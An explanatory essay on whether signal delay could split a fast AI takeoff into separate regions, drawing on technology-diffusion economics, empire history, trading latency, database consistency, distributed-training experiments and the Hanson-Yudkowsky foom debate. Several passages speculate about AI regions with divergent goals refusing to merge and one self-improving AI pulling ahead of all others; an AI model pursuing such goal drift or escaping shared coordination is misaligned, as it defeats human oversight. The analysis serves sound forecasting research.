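Their work extends a method from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31. Few records show when a technology first arrived in a country, so these economists infer the date from how its use grew. If two countries' growth curves have the same shape but one starts later, that country adopted the technology later. If one curve is lower throughout,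 that country uses the technology less.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag has clearly fallen, but the table exaggerates the decline. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag a country could have for 4G is 14 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it are left out of the average. For spindles, late adopters had more than two centuries to appear in the data. Lags are also measured from the date of invention, which makes solar power look slow because it was too expensive for most countries to want for decades after 1954.

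According to Comin and Mestieri, lags in adopting new technologies fell more in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in how much they used each technology widened. Non-Western countries used a given technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In the economists' model, differences in when technologies arrived and how much they were used account for about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival explains a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while lower use of technologies that had already arrived was the main cause in the twentieth.

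Incomplete spillover seems to explain this better than delay does. The newest technologies may be an exception. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use 4G about 35 percent more intensively than rich ones, perhaps because many never built extensive telephone lines. But Fink and colleagues measure use by how many people live within reach of a network, which reveals little about what people do with it.

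In a separate study, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly a country adopted a technology depended mainly on its education and skills, its type of government, its openness to trade and whether it already had the technology's predecessors. A faster cable does not directly change any of these factors.

### Did slow messages break up empires?

Sandberg's worry about rebellious provinces resembles a familiar account of how empires break up. When messages are slow, a ruler has to leave decisions to governors, who need soldiers and money to do the job and can use both to break away. Rome fits this fairly well. Its emperors faced enemies on the Rhine, the Danube and the Euphrates, too far apart for one court to manage, and after 395 the eastern and western halves always had separate rulers.

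If delay were the main cause, however, provinces with similar delays should tend to leave together. Thirteen of Britain's American colonies declared independence in 1776, but Nova Scotia, slightly closer to London than Massachusetts, stayed, and so did Jamaica, which was much further away. Spain ruled most of its American territory for about three centuries although letters took months. Messages were no slower in the 1810s and 1820s than in 1600, but Spain lost the mainland in those decades, after Napoleon had invaded Spain and removed its king.

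The British and Mongol empires broke up even though faster communication should also have made them last longer. The British Empire was at its largest around 1920, when cables already connected most of it to London. Most of it became independent in the decades after 1945, when governments also had radio and telephones. Two world wars had drained Britain's finances, and nationalist movements could use newspapers and radio too. The Mongols had relay riders who carried messages across Asia unusually fast for the time, but their empire split in the 1260s after a disputed succession.

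The effects of slow communication are hard to separate from the other effects of distance. A remote province gets both letters and troops late, but it is also expensive to defend, and its people are more likely to speak another language. By the 1870s an order telegraphed from London could reach India within a day, while soldiers still needed weeks to get there by sea.

A convincing test would compare states of similar size and wealth whose messages travelled at different speeds. The cases here support a weaker claim, that delay limits how closely a government can manage distant territories. Whether those territories break away seems to depend more on wars, money, succession and what their inhabitants want. This is consistent with Hanson's reply to Henson that cultures held together when messages took weeks.

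### Copying an AI system whole

In Henrich's equation, skills decay because people copy each other imperfectly. An exact copy of a model's weights loses nothing, so α, the term for copying loss, is zero. A data center cut off from the rest of the world would not lose skills for lack of learners, as long as it kept its files. Tasmania is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to AI systems in an isolated region.

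Exact copying also sets β to zero, which rules out improvement too, because progress in Henrich's model comes from copies that happen to be better than the original. AI developers have to get their improvements elsewhere, mostly from experiments. A region with more computing power can run more experiments, which gives it an advantage like that of a more populous region in Kremer's model, so that part of the historical evidence does apply to AI. Copying is still imperfect in one common case, when a laboratory trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The laboratory can observe what the rival's model does but not how, much like an apprentice watching a bone carver.

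Copying a whole AI system could greatly shorten the diffusion lag. Farming reached Britain with farmers, because the knowledge was of little use without people who had the skill. Copying a model's weights transfers both the knowledge and the ability to apply it, which a telegram could not do. The lag of about three months between the best closed and open models is already much shorter than the lags economists have measured for older technologies. However, it covers only the time until a comparable open model is available, not the time until people in most countries put it to use.

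Regions can't copy chips, power stations and factories the way they can copy a model. Two regions could receive the same model on the same day, but one might have the computing power to run a hundred times as many copies. If those copies did the research that produced the next model, the regions could diverge for the reason Comin and Mestieri found in the twentieth century, when places had the same technology but some used it far more than others.

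## Measurements from markets and databases that run into signal delay

Countries took decades to adopt new technologies, so a few milliseconds of signal delay made no difference. Some computer systems now react so fast that these milliseconds matter even between neighbouring cities. The clearest measurements come from financial exchanges, which record the time of every price change. Databases that keep copies of the same records on several continents also have to be designed around signal delay.

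### Chicago and New York

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared two assets that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. ES is a futures contract on the index that trades in Chicago, and SPY is a fund that holds the index's shares and trades in New York. Their prices should move together because both depend on the value of the same companies.

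Over a minute or more, price changes in closely related assets traded in Chicago and New York have a correlation of almost 1, where 1 would mean that they always moved in step. Over a millisecond, the correlation breaks down completely, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a branch of the American central bank. The cities are about 1,150 kilometres apart, so a signal needs almost 4 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 6 through a straight cable. A price change in Chicago therefore cannot affect New York within the same millisecond. Whether the two cities form a single market depends on the timescale.

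Distance is only one cause of the weak correlation. Prices move in small fixed steps, and in many milliseconds they don't move at all, which would weaken the correlation even between two exchanges in the same building.

If ES rises first, a fast trader can sell it in Chicago and buy SPY in New York before SPY catches up. This is arbitrage, and the trades help bring the prices back together. In 2005 the median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds, so most of the lag came from slow equipment and slow reactions. By 2011 the median was 7 milliseconds, close to the signal delay. A diffusion lag can therefore shrink almost to the physical limit when shrinking it is profitable enough. But a new way of training AI has to be tested and rebuilt before it is useful, whereas traders can use a price as soon as it arrives.

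The opportunities remained as profitable as before, and traders only had to be faster to take them. Traders also race within single exchanges. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found that they do so about once a minute in each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. A race typically lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres, so a computer on the other side of London would be too far away to compete. The six most active firms account for over 80 percent of the wins and losses. The paper estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

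Budish and colleagues propose to end the race by slowing the market down. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who got the news a tenth of a millisecond before a rival would benefit only if the auction closed between those two moments, which would happen about one time in a thousand. Rivals with very fast minds would need an enforced agreement to wait, like this one. An exchange can impose the wait because every order passes through its computers, but AI laboratories have no comparable gatekeeper.

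### Trading from the middle

For some trades, the best place for a computer is between two exchanges. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, noted that trading systems typically reacted in less than half a millisecond, while light takes 67 milliseconds to travel between opposite points on the Earth's surface. They consider two related prices that tend to return to their usual ratio after a disturbance. A computer that trades on the difference receives slightly old prices from both exchanges, and its orders take time to travel back. If τ is the signal delay between exchanges X and Y, the best site has a delay from X of

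τ × a_Y / (a_X + a_Y)

Here a_X and a_Y measure how fast prices on each exchange return to normal. If they are equal, the best site is halfway between the exchanges. If prices on X settle three times as fast as prices on Y, the best site is a quarter of the way from X to Y, because news from X goes out of date sooner. Using the rate at which shares change hands as a stand-in for a, Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped these sites for every pair of 52 major exchanges and found that many are in the ocean.

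Computers at the two exchanges could, in principle, place the same orders without the middle site by following a plan made in advance. But each exchange would see only half of every trade and might demand a large deposit because it could not immediately check that the other half balanced it. A middle site could send both exchanges proof that it had placed the two orders together. Copies of an AI system in different regions would have a similar problem. Even if they followed the same plan, an outsider in one region could not quickly confirm what the copy in the other was doing.

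If traders set up new exchanges all along the route, news might travel less well. In a second model, each exchange's price moves towards the average of its neighbours' prices, which arrive slightly late. If, for example, the exchanges were 300 kilometres apart and prices adjusted over about a second, a price swing that repeats every ten minutes would travel at only 30 kilometres a second and lose almost two thirds of its size over 3,000 kilometres. A swing that repeats 16 times a second would shrink as much within 30 kilometres and almost disappear by the next exchange. The model leaves out random local news, so real prices would follow this pattern less closely. Still, it suggests that a chain of local markets could share slow trends while each had its own fast ones.

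Sandberg expects something similar in a computing economy whose parts are too far apart to interact within one processing step. He uses the economist Paul Krugman's work on interstellar trade to argue that arbitrage would equalise interest rates between the parts but prices might still differ.

### When copies of a record must agree

Databases often keep copies of their records at several sites, so that users can reach a nearby copy and a fire at one site does not destroy the data. Suppose an account holds $100, and two people try to withdraw all of it at the same moment, one in London and one in Sydney. If the sites must agree before paying, only one person gets the money, and at least one has to wait for messages to travel between the cities. If each site pays immediately, both people get $100, and the bank has to reconcile the records later.

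The best-known result about this problem is the CAP theorem. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, explain its proof. The letters stand for three properties:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves as if a single server handled every request, one at a time.
- **Availability:** every request eventually gets a response.
- **Partition tolerance:** the system keeps its guarantees even if the network splits into groups of servers that cannot reach each other.

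According to the theorem, no system can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network may lose messages. Suppose the network loses every message from server A to server B. A user stores either 1 or 2 at A, and A confirms it. Another user then asks B for the number. B has received nothing from A, so it cannot determine which number was stored. It must either return a number that may be wrong or never respond.

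People often summarise the CAP theorem as "choose two of three", but Brewer has written that this was always misleading because it oversimplifies how the properties conflict. A system can be both consistent and available as long as messages arrive reliably and on time. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that after a split, the system may have to postpone some operations until the connection returns if it is to keep appearing as a single copy. Engineers already knew about this trade-off in the 1970s.

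A long delay can have the same effect as a lost connection. A server cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one, so unless there is a known limit on how long messages can take, it must choose between answering without the message and continuing to wait. The acceptable delay depends on how soon the user needs an answer. A tenth of a second is harmless to someone reading a web page, but it can be as damaging to a trading program as a lost connection.

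Distributed databases also face a trade-off when nothing has failed. In an article from the database company ScyllaDB (2024), the computer scientist Daniel Abadi explains that consistency requires coordination between sites, which takes time. Under PACELC, his extension of CAP, designers choose between availability and consistency when the network splits, and between a short delay and consistency the rest of the time. This second trade-off is more relevant than CAP to whether an intelligence explosion would split, because distance delays every message even if none is lost.

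Many databases make joint decisions by majority vote among their servers. If the servers split into two groups, at most one group has a majority and can keep making joint decisions. The other has to stop or limit itself to decisions that don't need a vote. The database avoids two conflicting histories, but some users lose service.

### Two sites a tenth of a second apart

Suppose two sites have a signal delay of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between opposite sides of the Earth, and each can make a thousand decisions a second. If every decision needs the other site's approval before the next can begin, a site waits 200 milliseconds for each round trip and can make only five decisions a second.

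Waiting does less harm when decisions don't depend on each other, because a site can send new proposals while it waits for replies to earlier ones. It still completes a thousand decisions a second, but each takes 200 milliseconds to become final.

If the sites act without asking each other, both run at full speed. But when one site makes a decision, it hasn't yet heard about the other's last 100 decisions, and the other will make about 100 more before it hears about this one. Each decision could conflict with any of about 200 others. If every decision changes one random record out of a million shared records, the sites will make conflicting changes about once every five seconds. If they share only a thousand records, there will be about 200 conflicts a second. A broken cable is much worse than a delay. After an hour without contact, the two sites will have made conflicting changes to about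 95 percent of the million records.

A site can also make most decisions alone and consult the other site only about some. The table shows how many decisions it completes per second if it stops to wait for each joint decision. The last column is for a site that works a thousand times faster, with the same signal delay.

| Share of decisions that must be joint | Site capable of 1,000 a second | Site capable of 1,000,000 a second |
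|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 834 | 4,975 |
| 1 in 100 | 334 | 500 |
| 1 in 10 | 48 | 50 |
| All | 5 | 5 |

If the sites make one decision in a thousand jointly, the slower site loses a sixth of its speed to waiting, while the faster site loses 99.5 percent. A thousandfold speedup therefore increases a site's output only sixfold, unless the site also makes fewer joint decisions or finds other work to do while it waits. This means a site gains more from making decisions alone as it gets faster.

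### How Spanner keeps order across continents

Google's database Spanner guarantees that if one transaction finishes before another starts, the earlier one gets the earlier timestamp, even if they happen on different continents. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Spanner* as the first system to give this guarantee at global scale.

Ordinary clocks cannot guarantee that timestamps match the order of transactions. If a clock in Tokyo is a few milliseconds slow, a transaction there could get an earlier timestamp than one that had already finished in Dublin. Spanner therefore uses a clock service called TrueTime, which gives a range that is certain to contain the correct time. Most of the reference clocks in each data center use GPS, and the rest are atomic. Other machines check their clocks against these every 30 seconds. Between checks, TrueTime assumes that a machine's clock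 may drift by 200 microseconds a second, so the possible error grows from about 1 millisecond to 7.

When Spanner records a transaction, it can use the latest time in the range as the timestamp and hold back the result until that time has certainly passed. Lecture slides from Princeton University call this "commit wait". If the clock may be wrong by 4 milliseconds either way, the wait is about 8 milliseconds. Any transaction that starts afterwards, anywhere in the world, gets a later timestamp. The sites don't have to exchange messages to agree on this order, because their clocks follow the same standard.

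Even with accurate clocks, a change has to reach a majority of the copies of the data, so writing takes longer when the copies are further apart. A round trip takes 60 milliseconds through 6,000 kilometres of cable and 3 milliseconds between data centers 300 kilometres apart. Google's advertising system kept five copies spread across the United States. Although global agreement was possible, Corbett and colleagues expected most other applications to use three to five data centers in a single region, accepting less protection against large disasters in exchange for a shorter delay.

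Reading is easier because a site can use any copy that is recent enough, without consulting the others. Sites around the world can all read the database exactly as it stood at a chosen past moment, so they can share a detailed common history even when they cannot agree quickly on what to do next.

Brewer (2017), in *Spanner, TrueTime & The CAP Theorem*, argues that Spanner is "effectively" both consistent and available because failures are so rare that users can ignore them. He suggests a standard of at most one failure in 100,000, or about five minutes a year if measured as time. Brewer works for Google and admits to liking the system, but he is clear that its availability is not 100 percent, so it does not break the CAP theorem.

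### Which decisions have to be joint

Few systems need agreement about everything. In Gilbert and Lynch's example of an online shop, the shopping cart can respond at once even if it occasionally loses a recent change, but the final bill has to be right. Carts are also easier to merge than bank withdrawals, because adding a book and then a lamp gives the same result as adding them in the opposite order.

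The need for agreement can also change over time. An airline can sell seats using slightly old information while a plane is nearly empty, but it needs more accurate information as the plane fills. Regions in an intelligence explosion might similarly need little coordination while they had plenty of chips and electricity, and much more once they were competing for the last of a shared supply.

Gilbert and Lynch also describe systems arranged in levels, with the whole world at the top and smaller areas below. Servers within a small area have better connections, so they can respond quickly and still agree, while the top level may have to accept slower responses or less consistency. This offers some practical support for the idea that a hierarchy could hold a large, fast system together. An AI project spread across continents could let each site choose its own experiments but require joint approval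 to change the system's goals or exceed a limit on total computing power. Developers who train one model across distant data centers also have to decide how often the sites must agree.

Markets and databases remain unified partly because their growth does not compound. When two prices move apart, traders profit by bringing them together, whereas hyperbolic growth widens the gap between isolated regions. A database copy that has been offline for an hour can catch up by applying the changes it missed. The copies that stayed online did not get better at making decisions during that hour, but an AI laboratory might.

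Databases also have no goals. Their servers usually run the same software for the same owner and merge records by the rule that owner has chosen. Majority voting keeps a database unified only because servers that lose contact with the majority stop when their software requires it. Traders have goals, often conflicting ones, but exchanges and courts enforce common rules on them. AI systems in separate regions might have different goals and no common enforcer, and a region whose goals had changed might refuse to merge.

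## Experiments in training AI across distant data centers

When a company trains one AI model in several data centers, each site keeps its own copy of the model, and the copies have to agree, like a bank's records in London and Sydney. But the copies also learn while they are out of contact, so they resemble regions in an intelligence explosion more closely than databases do. Researchers have tested how long the copies can train separately before the shared model performs worse.

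### Why ordinary training ties machines together

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. In each step, the chips process a large batch of text and calculate the gradient, a set of changes to the weights that would make the model predict that text better. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the average is ready. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, the technical chief of the company's cloud business, explains that one slow part holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle.

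Sending the gradients takes much longer than a signal takes to travel between the sites. If a model has a trillion weights and each site sends two bytes per weight, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, in every step. A link that carries one terabit a second needs 16 seconds to send them, about 530 times the 0.03 seconds light takes to cross 6,000 kilometres of fibre. If the chips needed 5 seconds to compute a step and then waited for the transfer to finish, they would be idle about three quarters of the time. Moving the sites closer together would hardly help unless it also gave them a faster link.

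Developers also split single copies of a model among many chips, which then have to communicate far more often. Many current models send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, which sit on different chips. The chipmaker NVIDIA says it keeps this traffic inside a rack of 72 chips because such models exchange data at every layer in every training step. Gradient traffic is lighter and less frequent, so it can travel further.

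*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that each layer-by-layer calculation takes at least 9 millionths of a second, however many chips share it. In the paper's simplified model, a network with 100 blocks needs 400 such calculations in sequence for each training step, which take at least 3.6 milliseconds. Waiting for a signal to cross 6,000 kilometres during each calculation would add 12 seconds to each step. Developers who train across a continent therefore usually keep each copy of the model at one site.

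### How far could synchronized training spread?

In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI planned a hypothetical training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. The plan would divide the run among 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern half of the country and join them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and each training step would take about 5 seconds.

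To send the gradients quickly enough, each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Sending the data would then take about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time would add 24 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during that time, training would take less than 5 percent longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and more than $150 billion for the computers.

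A 40,000-kilometre ring of fibre around the Earth would have a delay of 0.2 seconds. With links of the same capacity, the exchange would take about 8 percent as long as the computing. Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent even synchronized training from spanning the planet, though such training would need far more undersea cable capacity than MAREA's route has.

This conclusion depends on very large batches. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training needs fewer steps, but beyond a critical size the extra accuracy helps little. Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller experiments to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3 had 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, Epoch AI's run would need about 17 times as many steps, each lasting 0.27 seconds, and synchronization would take almost as long as computing.

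Erdil and Schneider-Joseph are less optimistic, mainly because they assume a batch of only 4 million tokens. In their model, chips start to sit idle waiting for data in three-month training runs of more than about 10^28 operations. Epoch AI's run would use five times that many. The model reaches a "latency wall" at about 10^31 operations, where the necessary steps can't fit into three months even if the developer buys more chips. They calculate this limit from delays inside chips and between neighbouring ones, so the added delay from long cables could only lower it. If data-parallel training spanned the planet and each exchange took 0.2 seconds, at most 39 million steps would fit into three months. Epoch AI's run needs only 1.8 million.

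### Training apart and merging

Another approach is to make the copies communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps. Site m ends up with slightly different weights, θ_m.
3. The sites send each other the differences, θ − θ_m, and average them.
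4. A second optimizer uses this average to update the original weights. It also continues partly in the direction of earlier merges, which works much better than averaging the weights alone.
5. Every site receives the result and starts again.

If the trillion-weight model took 5 seconds per step and its sites merged their copies every 500 steps, they would train for about 42 minutes before each 16-second exchange over the same one-terabit link. These exchanges would slow training by only 0.6 percent.

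Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of synchronized training using eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), drawing on later experiments, estimates that going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6.

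Later versions reduce the waiting further. One sends the model in fragments, a few at a time, while training continues. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version. This keeps every site working but means the copies will differ slightly, a tradeoff that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compares to one faced by database designers.

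The table lists some of the larger experiments. The figures for INTELLECT-1 come from the Covenant-72B paper, and those for NVIDIA's test from Epoch AI.

| Experiment | Weights | Sites | Connection | When copies exchange updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Every 100 steps |
| NVIDIA's test | 340 billion | 2 | 1,000 km apart | Every step |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 regions of the United States | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | One fragment at a time, during training |
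| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | Internet | Every 30 steps |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

The loss of quality seems to be small. Among models with 5 billion weights, the one trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 percent on language tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the one trained synchronously. In the same paper, models with 2 billion weights gained five or six points on the language tests when they trained on five times as much data. At that rate, losing a third of the computing power, as Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 implies, should lower scores by one or two points. Decoupled DiLoCo probably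 loses less than that, though scores on single tests vary enough between runs to hide a small loss.

Covenant-72B is a harder test, because its sites belonged to strangers who could join or leave at any time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checked whether each participant's update improved the model before adding it to the average. At least 70 participants contributed. Each site sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, compressed, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This made each message 146 times smaller. Because sites also merged only every 30 steps, total traffic fell about 4,400-fold compared with sending full gradients at every step.

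Lidin and colleagues report that training Covenant-72B took 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing. At their stated limit of 500 megabits a second, downloading updates from 20 sites should take about ten minutes, so the real connections were probably faster. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent and LLaMA-2 scored 84.3. LLaMA-2 was trained on almost twice as much text, and the text differed in quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025.

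Sites can merge their models without showing each other their data. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three American laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, trained a shared prototype this way by averaging their models' weights after each round, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*.

### What Microsoft and Google do across sites

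The largest developers can afford dedicated cables, so they have less need to reduce communication. Microsoft has connected a data center in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, and says they work together on a single training job. Russinovich says the company needs more infrastructure than one site can hold, and Microsoft spread it out because of the availability of land and power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment in Atlanta alone can draw 636 megawatts.

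Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" for communication between chips inside a building. Microsoft built the Atlanta data center on two floors to shorten the cables between them. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel from Wisconsin to Atlanta by fibre. That delay is negligible if the sites exchange gradients every few seconds, but it would make training impractically slow if they had to communicate at every layer of the model.

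Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, although it did not make clear how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 was trained across nearby buildings. In 2026 Google Cloud announced a network that can join more than a million of its chips at several sites into one training cluster.

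These announcements describe what the networks can do but don't include measurements of how efficiently a frontier model trained on them. The published experiments include measurements, but for much smaller models. Together, this evidence makes it likely that developers can train large models across a continent, though the cost at the largest scale remains uncertain. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it, because long links add points of failure and complicate the engineering.

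### When the copies drift apart

Copies that train alone for too long become harder to merge. Suppose one site raises a particular weight and another lowers it by the same amount. Each change may improve that site's copy because other weights changed with it, but averaging the copies cancels both changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) calls this interference and tests whether methods developed for merging separately trained models also help here.

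How quickly the problem grows depends on the method. Epoch AI says that DiLoCo loses only a little performance with up to 500 steps between merges, while Lidin and colleagues, who used 30 steps, say that INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 made its model worse. The experiments differ in model size, compression and number of sites, so they don't establish a single safe interval.

Copies can also suffer if they merge often but rarely at the same time. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a model on eight groups of chips, the slowest of which ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and added further random differences in speed. They compared three rules for merging:

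| Rule | Time spent on useful work | Language tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one group is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge when one is ready, after a short extra wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Under the second rule, the central program usually merged one group at a time. No group lost contact, and each received updates more often than before, but the shared model reflected first one group's work and then another's, rather than an average. Having the central program wait at most one training step repaired nearly all the damage. The groups kept training during the wait, so they lost no working time. This supports the idea that small, well-timed pauses can keep a fast system unified, though here one owner controlled all the groups and could impose the wait.

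Copies of a model trained in different data centers may not need to match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the usual merge with partial mixing, which leaves small differences between the copies. The resulting models performed almost as well as those trained with ordinary DiLoCo, and the chips spent less time waiting. But training became less stable as the copies were allowed to differ more, so developers still have to limit those differences.

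These experiments are the closest to a regional takeoff, but they cover only its mildest form. All copies of the model start with the same weights, learn from similar data and have the same training objective, and their weights are averaged before they diverge much. Regions that spent months apart might adopt different network designs. They could then no longer average their weights, because a weight in one model would have no counterpart in the other. They could still exchange ideas, data and finished models, so they would keep sharing technology long after they could no longer merge into one model.

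### Why reinforcement learning and teams of agents tolerate distance

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The attempts are independent, so different sites can generate them without communicating with each other. Each site sends back text and scores, and occasionally receives new weights.

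The text of a 10,000-token attempt takes up about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, while the gradient of the trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes. The new weights are as large as the gradient, but they can arrive late. Epoch AI says sites often generate attempts with a version of the model two to five steps old. If each step took a minute, a two-step lag would give the weights two minutes to arrive, so a link of about 130 gigabits a second would be enough. Light delay on Earth would take up less than a thousandth of that time.

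INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, was trained this way on attempts generated by more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Generating the attempts used four times as much computing power as the training. So as developers spend more on reinforcement learning and on having models write training data, a larger share of their work can take place far from the main site. Epoch AI notes that when old versions of the model generate the attempts, the training site has to process them again with the current weights.

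A team of AI agents needs even less contact, since its members can work on separate parts of a project and exchange messages. At 100 tokens a second, a current model could write only ten tokens, or seven or eight English words, while a signal travels to the far side of the Earth. A 500-token message takes 5 seconds to write at that speed, so the journey adds only 2 percent to the time. Epoch AI points out that users often wait seconds for a current model to produce the first token of an answer, while placing computers closer to them would save about 25 milliseconds.

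### What would have to speed up

The delay ratio of current AI therefore depends on which step the sites must take together. The table assumes a signal delay of 0.1 seconds, and the last column shows how much faster each process would have to become for its ratio to reach 1.

| Basic step | Duration | Delay ratio | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one token | 10 milliseconds | 10 | None |
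| Writing a 500-token message | 5 seconds | 0.02 | 50 times |
| A synchronized training step in Epoch AI's example | 5 seconds | 0.02 | 50 times |
| Training between merges in Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 0.00008 | 12,000 times |
| An eight-hour task for an agent | 8 hours | 0.000003 | 290,000 times |
| A training run | 3 months | 0.00000001 | 80 million times |

Distance would affect conversation between agents first. At 5,000 tokens a second, an agent would take no longer to write a 500-token message than the network would take to deliver it. Developers would then have good reason to put agents that talk constantly in the same building and send finished work between buildings. Day-to-day research would become more local, but a useful result could still reach every site long before anyone finished the next training run.

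Distance would split the research itself only if the cycle of testing an idea, training a model and using it to find the next idea shrank from months to about a second. That would require far faster hardware, or ways to improve a model without a long training run.

A change in training methods could make distance matter sooner. Epoch AI warns that a new technique might need so much communication that only a single large site could use it. Developers with such sites would gain an advantage, and each site might run its own improvement loop. Models might also keep learning from their daily work, in which case copies in different regions would continually diverge unless their owners merged them often.

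## Forecasts of takeoff: one leading project or several

Most forecasts of takeoff compare companies and countries rather than physical regions, because a company can share results between data centers on two continents overnight, while rival laboratories on the same street may not learn each other's methods for months. Forecasters therefore disagree mainly about spillover, meaning how much developers will benefit from each other's progress. If spillover stays high, many developers accelerate together and the takeoff is global. A developer that comes to rely almost entirely on its own results can pull ahead of everyone else, which makes the takeoff local.

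### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether improvements spread

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs in late 2008 about whether takeoff would have one leading project or several, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expects "foom", his word for a "fast, local increase in capability". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his explanation that "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years.

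Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can make almost anything more cheaply than anyone else. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the tools did not make them radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

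Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on each other's supplies keep competitors close together. A lead grows when early wins help produce later ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He pointed out that one form of life eliminated all trace of others on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread to many societies. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

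Yudkowsky's best argument is that one AI's improvements would not easily spread to others. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that none could use what another had learned. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for a program built differently. General insights could spread, but only to systems that understood AI research well enough to apply them. Such a system could already improve itself, so Yudkowsky expected one to take off before a community of them could form. Even if the systems did trade improvements, humans would be unable to adopt them.

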